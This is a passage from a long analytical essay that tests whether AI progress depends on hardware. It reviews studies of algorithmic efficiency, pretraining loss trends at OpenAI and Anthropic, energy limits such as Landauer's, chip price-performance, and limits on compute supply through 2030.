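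They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and recorded how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Most components changed the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including that of the Transformer design itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Even after adding other studies' findings on inventions they did not test, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

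Next they trained Transformers and LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced after 2017, at various sizes up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated these results to the amounts of computing that researchers used in 2017, the factor was about 77.

The gap widens because the two curves have different slopes. As computing *C* grows, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to *C*^−p for an LSTM and *C*^−q for a Transformer, where *q* is larger than *p*. If an LSTM uses computing *C*, the Transformer can match it with *C* divided by some factor *f*, and a little algebra gives

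*f(C) ∝ C^(1 − p/q)*

If *p* were four fifths of *q*, for example, the exponent would be 0.2, and every 100,000-fold increase in computing would make the Transformer's advantage ten times as large, even if nobody invented anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold when they extrapolate to 2023 levels of computing. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. The 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling rule, which corrected the balance between model size and training data, accounts for another factor of 3.7. In logarithmic terms, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain, and the benefit of both depends on scale.

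This also makes the speed of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer, while training compute kept growing. Algorithms would seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with the first Transformer. Some of the progress that earlier studies credited to algorithms therefore came from growth in computing, much as the second version of Hanson's hypothesis suggests.

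However, leading models in 2023 had thousands of times as many parameters as the largest in these experiments, and small errors in the slopes would compound over such a long extrapolation. The reconstruction also leaves out improvements in training data, because the published estimates were too uncertain.

Better data may contribute a great deal to AI progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, used the combinations to train small models, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With the largest training budget, 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as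 efficient, a gain of a little under twofold a year, with no increase in scale.

The small gain from models is consistent with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han think that model research mattered mainly because it prevented the failures that occur as training runs grow, which made larger amounts of computing usable. The gain from data is harder to fit into Hanson's account. It came from collecting more text and filtering it better, and was found in models that are tiny by current standards. Patel and Han suspect that the gain would be smaller in large models, because their spare capacity makes bad text less harmful.

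Davidson raises a different objection, that scale-dependence distorts a comparison across a decade much more than one across a single year. In his example, again with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new methods seem to have made training 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company would test its 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the efficiency gain is 2.5-fold, which on a logarithmic scale is about three quarters of the 3.3-fold gain.

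The correction is small because the 2025 methods already include the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with computing power, but it helps the old and new methods equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. Davidson's reasoning is sound, but how much progress would remain at a real company has to be measured, and he asks AI companies to publish the data needed.

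### How much computing it takes to find a better method

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied the second kind of dependence, on experiments. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computing used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

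Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible if a regulator had limited researchers' computing. A limit equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out about half. So would a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used by the tens of thousands in 2024. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Barnett concluded that limits on computing alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

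Gundlach and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress depended on computing. This is consistent with Barnett's result, because they estimated how much computing it takes to benefit from a method, whereas Barnett estimated how much it takes to find one. The Transformer illustrates the difference. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, so neither limit would have stopped them. But its advantage over the LSTM has since grown with the size of training runs, so a world with little computing would have gained much less from it.

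The two studies do point to different conclusions about methods that look unimpressive at small scale. The Transformer was clearly better than an LSTM even in small experiments, but a researcher with eight chips might well discard a method that saves 10 percent in a small model and never learn that it would save three quarters in a large one. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, so his totals leave out most of the later work confirming that the method works at scale. They also leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more computing than the successful ones.

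Counting innovations equally is another weakness, because one may have been worth more than all the others together. Half of the innovations could therefore have brought nearly all of the benefit or very little of it.

Experiments are also becoming more expensive. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while price-performance rose only about 1.3-fold. If the growth in operations continued to 2028, the median innovation would need 10^24 operations and about a thousand H100s. Hanson would expect this growth, since he thinks researchers work through the ideas that each generation of hardware allows. But the same growth would occur if researchers simply used whatever machines they had. Barnett found that experiments used more operations where researchers had more hardware,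 and he expected researchers to use less computing if it became scarce.

One company's results suggest that AI training methods can improve without more computing power. Magic, an AI company with far fewer chips than the leading laboratories, announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one fiftieth of the computing. The training run used around half as many operations as GPT-3's did in 2020 and cost roughly $500,000. Because that much computing was already available six years earlier, growth in scale cannot explain the saving. However, the $500,000 does not include the years Magic spent developing the method.

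### A model where all progress comes from computing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* turns a strong form of Hanson's hypothesis into equations. The time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*:

*Y = F(A × C)*

Efficiency improves at a rate that depends on its present level and on *E*, the computing available for experiments:

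*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help. A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find, because each further percentage gain in efficiency requires more experimental computing than the one before. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *E^λ / A^β*. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, and so in the long run

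*growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E*

If experimental computing (*E*) stopped growing, *A* would keep rising, so the fraction would shrink and efficiency growth would decline towards zero. This is Hanson's prediction that algorithmic gains slow when hardware gains do.

If training and experiments keep constant shares of research computing, both terms grow in proportion to the total, so halving the growth in computing halves the growth in the time horizon. At OpenAI, horizons and research computing grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. The comparison within the Llama and Qwen families implies that larger training runs alone would have produced a little under half of that growth in horizons, and better algorithms the rest. That is close to Grace's split for chess and Go, but in this model growth in computing also drives the improvement in algorithms.

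OpenAI projects that computing will grow at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. For AI that can do month-long tasks, the study forecasts a delay of four years at a 50 percent success rate and seven years at 80 percent. The delay is longer at 80 percent because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress towards it would occur during the slow period. Delays would also be longer if larger training runs brought diminishing returns, and the time horizons of the largest Llama models hint that they do. AI that can do week-long tasks half the time would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

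All of these delays come from slower growth in spending, because the forecast assumes that price-performance keeps improving as before. The same proportionality gives a rough estimate of the delay from slower improvement in chips. The table below starts from the study's seven-month doubling time and assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. It also assumes that price-performance rises 1.3-fold a year and the economy grows by 3 percent a year.

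| Price-performance | Spending on AI computing | Growth in computing per year | Horizon doubles every | Horizon doublings per economic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps improving | Keeps its past pace | 4.1-fold | 7 months | 40 |
| Stops improving | Keeps its past pace | 3.2-fold | 8.6 months | 33 |
| Keeps improving | Grows only as fast as the economy | 1.34-fold | 34 months | 8 |
| Stops improving | Grows only as fast as the economy | 1.03-fold | 28 years | 0.8 |

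If hardware price-performance stopped improving, the pace of AI progress relative to economic growth would fall by less than a fifth while spending keeps growing rapidly, but by nine tenths once spending grows only as fast as the economy. Premise 1 therefore matters much more in the long run than it has during the recent investment boom.

These results depend on the assumption that experimental computing is the only input to algorithmic progress, which the study cannot test. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models shows that larger training runs lengthen time horizons in a regular way, but does not show whether more experiments produce better algorithms. Time horizons, computing and the number of researchers all grew exponentially over the period, so historical data alone cannot separate the effect of computing from that of researchers.

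An appendix adds researchers to the equation and, using estimates for OpenAI, gives them about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and experimental computing one third. Halving the growth of computing still reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent. Computing matters almost as much as before because it has grown much faster than OpenAI's staff, which increased 1.6-fold a year, and because larger training runs still need it. This could change if AI systems did the research themselves, since their numbers might grow much faster than a human staff.

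The model has also fitted less well since it was published. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months instead of every seven. By the same proportionality, this would have required compute to grow about 12-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold, but Epoch AI's figures show no such jump in training compute. Compute used for experiments may have grown faster, but a likelier explanation is reasoning models, which came from a change of method.

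### The drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, offers more direct evidence against a tight link between AI progress and hardware: OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted AI developers to adopt the measure as a shared safety standard. Companies usually keep such figures secret because competitors can use them to judge how far ahead or behind they are.

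The losses measure how well each model, before any later training, predicts code from OpenAI's own codebase that it had not seen. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to each piece of code that comes next. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the company's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

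METR fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict that the decline would slow, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing than the last.

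How much of the acceleration computing could explain depends on how fast OpenAI's pretraining runs had been growing before. If they had already been growing fivefold a year, and that growth had produced the slow decline, computing alone could not explain the acceleration. Even without diminishing returns, the runs would have had to start growing about 90,000-fold a year, so nearly all of the acceleration would have to come from better methods or data.

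But the earlier runs may not have been growing steadily. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to the commenter, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied the research it had stored up, and then used computing it had been unable to use. If available computing grew fivefold a year and the growth went unused for two years, OpenAI could then increase its use 25-fold in a short time.

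The figures fit this account fairly well. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, an average of nearly 0.06 a year, so the recent rate is two to three times the average for the whole period. Only comparing the recovery with the stall gives a factor of seven. gw does not claim that this account is definitely right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. Losses and release dates are not enough to divide the fall between computing and algorithms, because that requires knowing how much computing went into each model.

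Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a concern that the losses may not account for a change, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024, in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the first line too flat, but it could not have produced a fall that began two years later. There is also little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

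Pretraining progress did not follow hardware closely, even on the account that gives computing the largest role. OpenAI's research computing kept growing through 2025 while loss barely moved, and no change in chip prices could explain the sudden drop in loss in February 2026. Over a few years, a company's skill at using its computing can matter more than how much it has. Algorithmic gains therefore need not slow as soon as hardware gains do, or by as much. This doesn't refute Hanson's prediction, which concerns longer periods and a lasting slowdown in hardware.

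*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, shows that pretraining loss has fallen over time at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. The curves cannot show which company has the better models, because the scores also depend on the test data and on how each model divides text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also stressed that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

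Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's capability index. Before reasoning models, scores on the index rose 6 points a year, and at that rate a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

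The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell sharply but progress on the index continued at the same rate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered a hypothesis on 5 December to explain this. Models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, a skill that loss does not measure. If this is right, a steady rise in capability could have come mainly from better reasoning in one period and better pretraining in the next.

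Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress occurs without any improvement in pretraining loss. Among downloadable reasoning models with equally good base models, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as the best models' scores did (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). The studies by Barnett and by Gundlach and colleagues do not cover this part of progress. It still depends on hardware, since reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning both use a lot of computing, but no comparable study has measured how much of it would remain if computing stopped growing.

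## Whether hardware progress is slowing

### Four things called hardware progress

AI progress depends heavily on computing, so a hardware slowdown would affect it. Whether hardware progress has begun to slow depends on what you measure.

Hardware progress can mean a rise in transistor density, energy efficiency, price-performance or total compute. Transistor density is the number of transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, that fit into a given area. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, mainly concerns density. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per joule. Price-performance is the amount of computing a dollar buys.

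Until about 2004, a smaller transistor needed proportionally less power, so chipmakers could double the number on a chip without increasing its power use. Coyle and Hampton (2023) explain in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that when this stopped, heat kept chipmakers from raising clock speeds. Chips still improved, partly because chipmakers put several processors on each one.

The chip industry's own roadmap projects little further growth in transistor density. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that, in the roadmap's 2022 edition, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank that much in both directions, a chip would hold about 60 percent more of them, a gain that would take sixteen months at the pace of Moore's law. Ho and colleagues consider the roadmap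 pessimistic because more fundamental arguments suggest that much smaller transistors are possible.

The relevant measure of whether hardware gains will slow is price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys. Transistor density and energy efficiency matter to an AI developer only to the extent that they make computing cheaper. Total compute also depends on spending, which cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

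### The limit Hanson expected around 2035

Hanson's main reason to expect a slowdown comes from physics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit:

*E = kT ln 2*

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Ordinary logic gates constantly erase information. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and you usually can't work out the inputs from the output.

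Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, expected the energy used per gate operation to fall to Landauer's limit around 2035. After that, it could fall further only in *reversible* computers, which keep enough information to run each step backwards and so rarely erase a bit. Reversible gates have to change state gradually, or *adiabatically*, and the energy they lose per operation is proportional to their speed. Halving a gate's speed halves that loss, but you then need two gates to do the same work in the same time.

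Hanson worked out what this does to the cost of computing. Suppose a gate costs *p* per second to own and performs *s* operations per second. The hardware cost of each operation is then *p/s*. Energy and cooling add *q·s*, where *q* is their price for one operation at a speed of one, so

*cost per operation = p/s + q·s*

Running the gate slowly wastes hardware, and running it fast wastes energy. The cost is lowest where its derivative, *−p/s² + q*, equals zero, which happens at *s = √(p/q)*. At that speed both terms equal *√(pq)*, so half of the budget goes on hardware and half on energy and cooling, and the total is

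*lowest cost per operation = 2√(pq)*

If *p* and *q* both start at 1, the best speed is 1 and an operation costs 2. If gates then become four times as cheap while energy and cooling costs stay the same, *p* falls to a quarter, the best speed falls to a half, and an operation costs 1. The same budget buys four times as many gates, but each runs half as fast, so it buys only twice as much computing. If gates became sixteen times as cheap, the budget would buy only four times as much. On a logarithmic scale, progress is half as fast as before.

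The halving assumes that *q* doesn't improve. If *q* also fell fourfold, an operation would cost a quarter as much, as before. Hanson thought cooling technology would change little, because the best large-scale method is to pump cool fluid through pipes. But *q* also includes the energy a gate loses at a given speed, so better reversible circuits would lower it. Half the old rate is therefore a reasonable guess if only manufacturing improves, but a low one if engineers also get better at building reversible circuits.

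### How far chips are from the limit

Hanson's date was a fair extrapolation of the long-run trend. Three years after his post, *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) made a similar calculation for a leading Intel processor. Processors' energy efficiency had doubled every 1.57 years since 1946, and at that rate the gap between the Intel processor and Landauer's limit would close in less than 18 years, or by about 2034.

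Efficiency has improved more slowly since 2000, doubling about every 2.7 years, according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite. Leading AI chips have improved somewhat faster, doubling in efficiency every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

Estimates of how far hardware is from Landauer's limit vary with what they count as an operation. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy of one switching event at about 10,000 times the limit, while *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) gives 100,000 times as typical for logic gates. If energy efficiency improves at the pace of AI chips, the smaller gap would close around 2050 and the larger around 2059. The 2035 date now looks at least fifteen years too early for reaching Landauer's limit itself.

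But conventional chips will probably stop improving well before they reach it. Ho and colleagues estimated where, using two sources of energy loss:

1. *Switching transistors.* A transistor that stores a bit reliably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, and even a simple 4-bit multiplication has to switch at least 30 transistors.
2. *Charging wires.* Each signal has to charge the wire that carries it. The energy this takes depends on the wire's length, the square of the voltage, and its capacitance, which has hardly changed per centimetre since 2007.

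They gave each quantity a range and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to get a distribution for the best possible efficiency. Its middle value is about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. At recent rates of improvement, chips would reach that level in 16 to 21 years, or between about 2039 and 2044 counting from 2023. The estimate is rough, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. If the true room for improvement is five times smaller, AI chips improving at their recent pace would reach the limit in about 2034.

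Hanson's date is therefore more plausible than his reason for it. The limit he named is decades away, but a practical limit with a similar effect could arrive within a few years of 2035.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the limit even closer, describing the efficiency trend as already flattening near a floor of about 100 femtojoules (10^−13 joules) per operation. An H100 uses about 700 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, so this floor would allow only a sevenfold gain. The paper cites Ho and colleagues in support, but their middle estimate works out at about 3.5 femtojoules, roughly thirty times lower. The flattening does not show up in AI chips either. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which has entries up to September 2026, still puts their annual efficiency improvement at roughly 40 percent.

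### Prospects for reversible chips

Michael Frank switched from AI to reversible computing in the 1990s, when he realised how much energy AI would use (Quanta Magazine, 2025). He and a team at the company Vaire have since built a test chip, Ice River, that recovers some of its electrical energy instead of turning it all into heat. *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* (Science News) reports that Ice River used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Conventional AI chips improve their energy efficiency by about that much in a year, so the result matters as a demonstration of the technique rather than for the energy saved.

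A larger gain may be possible. Sandia National Laboratories (2023) modelled chips on the industry roadmap to 2037 and concluded that present technology could become orders of magnitude more efficient, but only if designers applied reversible and adiabatic methods aggressively. Hannah Earley of Vaire told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's speed cuts its power use to a quarter, the same trade-off as in Hanson's formula, so two slow chips match one fast one for half the electricity. AI suits this approach because it already divides its calculations among many chips.

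*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) raises the main technical doubt, arguing that reversible logic would save little energy in conventional chips because they lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and the circuits that boost signals along them. Charging the wires gradually would avoid part of this loss but would require redesigning the whole chip. No one has yet shown that such a chip can compete on cost, so reversible computing makes Hanson's slower rate of progress somewhat plausible but doesn't guarantee even that rate.

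### Why expensive chips delay the effect

Energy limits don't affect price-performance much until energy is a large part of the cost, and so far it isn't. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. In Hanson's formula, by contrast, energy and cooling take half of the budget.

By these figures, if efficiency had stopped improving with the H100, even free chips would have cut the cost of an operation by only a factor of eleven, because the electricity bill would remain. If efficiency improves another 207-fold and the price of electricity stays the same, the cost can fall by at most a factor of about 2,300. At Hanson's historical rate, a fall that large would take 22 years.

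The slowdown would begin before the end of that period, as energy became a larger share of the cost. Much of a chip's price is the seller's margin, and power already costs nearly as much as making one more chip, according to Ho and colleagues. If margins fell, energy would therefore limit progress sooner.

### What a dollar has bought

In the most recent measurement, AI chips' computing power per dollar grew faster than Hanson's historical rate of about 41 percent a year. Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid, and found that the ratio grew 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

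Growth was uneven over the period that average covers. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still buying the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Twelve quarters with one large change of generation are weak evidence of a trend, and a measurement in mid-2024 would have suggested that progress had nearly stopped.

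However, a longer comparison gives the same growth rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an increase of 49 percent a year.

Coyle and Hampton, studying the years before 2023, concluded instead that price-performance growth slowed after 2015 for both ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that AI developers adopted. They combined standard performance tests with release prices for CPUs and used Epoch's data for GPUs. They reported the rates as slopes of base-10 logarithms, which the table below converts into ordinary annual growth. The last column shows how much price-performance would improve in 21 years, about how long the world economy takes to double at its recent pace.

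| Hardware | Period | Growth in price-performance per year | Gain per economic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in general (Hanson) | Four decades to 2013 | 41% | 1,400-fold |
| CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2000–2005 | 57% | 12,000-fold |
| CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2005–2015 | 23% | 80-fold |
| CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 3% | 2-fold |
| GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2006–2015 | 39% | 1,000-fold |
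| GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 21% | 50-fold |
| AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 49% | 4,300-fold |

The table shows that AI chips have kept up with Hanson's trend, while CPUs have not. It cannot show that AI chips are improving faster than the trend, because small differences in annual growth become very large over a doubling. Epoch's confidence interval alone runs from about 640-fold to 42,000-fold.

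The 3 percent figure for CPUs probably overstates how much their progress has slowed. It averages four tests, and price-performance got worse on one of them, which measures the speed of a single task with decimal numbers. Without that test, the average is about 9 percent. Coyle and Hampton also point to chip shortages during the pandemic and growing demand for this kind of calculation, which could each have raised prices without a change in the technology. Even 9 percent is far below the rates of earlier decades.

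### Number formats, specialised chips and margins

GPU progress appears to have slowed to 21 percent a year and then sped up to 49 percent, but much of that change comes from the two studies measuring different things. Coyle and Hampton counted operations on 32-bit numbers. AI developers have moved to shorter numbers, because neural networks tolerate the rounding errors, and to chips with circuits built for their matrix arithmetic.

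The circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a 4-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth as much as a 16-bit one. Epoch partly adjusts for this by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. Under this measure, performing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as progress. But the same circuitry could perform up to four times as many operations on those shorter numbers, which Epoch would count as up to a doubling in performance.

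Hardware improves more slowly when the number format is held fixed. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the 16-bit performance of AI hardware grew 36 percent a year. Epoch AI's announcement of a hardware database said that raw operations per second grew around 20 percent a year, with further gains from specialised circuits and shorter number formats. These figures measure performance per chip rather than per dollar, but they suggest that much of the recent pace has come from adapting chips to AI.

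Chipmakers can't keep lowering numerical precision indefinitely. The newest formats already use 4 bits, and nobody can go below one. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per multiplication as the arithmetic requires, so specialisation could add at most another factor of ten. If both sources of improvement ran out and nothing replaced them, price-performance might grow at about 21 percent a year, the rate Coyle and Hampton found for 32-bit GPUs. The gain each time the economy doubles would then fall from thousands-fold to about 50-fold, long before chips reached Landauer's limit.

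Sellers' profit margins also distort the figures. Most spending goes to Nvidia, which charges far more for a chip than it costs to make. Google and Amazon have partner companies make chips to their own designs, and Epoch counts what they pay those partners as the chips' cost. Google's TPU v6e therefore provides about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. If every buyer could get computing at Google's cost, the change would, without any improvement in chips, look like more than two years of technical progress.

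A similar shift may be under way. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. A shortage can have the opposite effect, because sellers' price increases hide real technical progress.

Peak operations per second are also an incomplete measure of what a chip can do, and they understate how fast hardware is improving for running AI agents. The speed of agents on long tasks often depends on how quickly chips can fetch data from memory and exchange it with one another. Epoch built an index that accounts for both and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

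### Growth in total compute

The supply of AI computing power is growing much faster than price-performance, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

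Epoch's sales table shows that the amount of computing sold per quarter grew 40-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly spending on chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while better chips increased the computing that each dollar bought 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for three quarters of the growth.

In the final year, from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, price-performance overtook spending as the main source of growth in computing. It rose 1.8-fold, while spending rose only 1.6-fold. One year that included the switch to Blackwell doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that price-performance can contribute more than spending even while spending is rising quickly.

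The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, faster than chip sales. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four to six for that growth. If training compute keeps growing fivefold while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of new computing that a leading run uses will roughly double every year. Longer runs can sustain the growth in training compute a little longer, and the leading companies can take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. But a company cannot use more than all of the world's chips, so training compute must eventually grow no faster than the chip supply.

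### What could limit supply before 2030

AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. If computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, power demand will grow about 1.8-fold a year and pass 500 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That is more than three times the 156 gigawatts that McKinsey, as quoted by The Information, projects for data centres that year. If AI data centres reached only 156 gigawatts by then, computing would grow a little less than twofold a year.

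Power may not be what limits the growth of AI computing. In a December 2025 newsletter, Epoch argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. The record for the power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel also expects the United States to supply enough power, by adding 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid improvements.

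*Chips and memory.* Patel instead expects the shortage to come in chip manufacturing, above all in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his remarks, reports that he expects memory and processors to be the limits by 2030. This is one analyst's forecast, reported secondhand, but demand for AI chips did exceed supply in November 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic could not add servers fast enough for its customers, who ran into usage limits and outages.

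Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the extra capacity needed to continue the present trend through 2030 would cost more than $20 trillion. Investment in computing infrastructure had doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of US output by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June, Epoch projected that the capital spending of five of the largest data-centre owners would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or outside money to keep expanding.

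The Information concluded from the state of the market that capital, rather than computing, was becoming the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagreed about the near term, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But a leading AI company may find investors more easily than the smaller firms that build and rent out data centres, and The Information's panel included executives from three of those smaller firms. Both views could therefore be right about different parts of the industry.

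Any of these limits could slow growth without stopping it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from more than a hundred experts, says that AI progress could plausibly slow by 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, but could equally continue at its present rate or accelerate. A slowdown in the growth of total compute is easier to predict, because continuing the present trend would take more money and power than anyone has announced plans to provide.

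### A slowdown in forecasts, but not yet in AI chips

Hanson's premise compares hardware with other kinds of innovation, which have not been speeding up. Coyle and Hampton studied computing to find out whether computers were responsible for the slowdown in productivity growth in many countries since the mid-2000s. CPU progress has slowed so sharply since 2015 that CPUs have almost certainly lost ground to other technologies. AI chips, however, have matched or exceeded the historical trend of computing while productivity elsewhere grew slowly. For AI hardware, the relative slowdown is a forecast that does not yet appear in the data.

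The forecast is fairly strong when measured in economic doublings. At recent rates, conventional chips have roughly one economic doubling of efficiency gains left. Even an economy that doubled every month would need the same engineering advances to make those gains, and would then reach the same limit. If human-level AI were 10 or 20 doublings away, as Hanson supposed, nearly all of them would come after conventional chips had stopped becoming more efficient.

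If reversible computing then allowed progress at half the old logarithmic rate, each economic doubling would bring about 40 times as much computing per dollar, instead of 1,400 times. That would still be very fast compared with most technologies, but a large loss for AI. If human-level AI is only one or two economic doublings away, as the more recent surveys imply, much of the remaining progress could happen before the physical limit has any effect. In that case, the more immediate risks to hardware growth are that chipmakers run out of shorter number formats and that investors stop increasing their spending.

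## Whether growth would depend less on innovation once workers can be copied

### Where growth comes from now

Hanson's third premise, that growth will depend less on innovation, can be tested without forecasting progress in chips. Economists use growth accounting to separate growth due to innovation from growth due to accumulation.

Felipe and McCombie (2023), in *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth*, give the usual formula:

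*output growth = productivity growth + (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth)*

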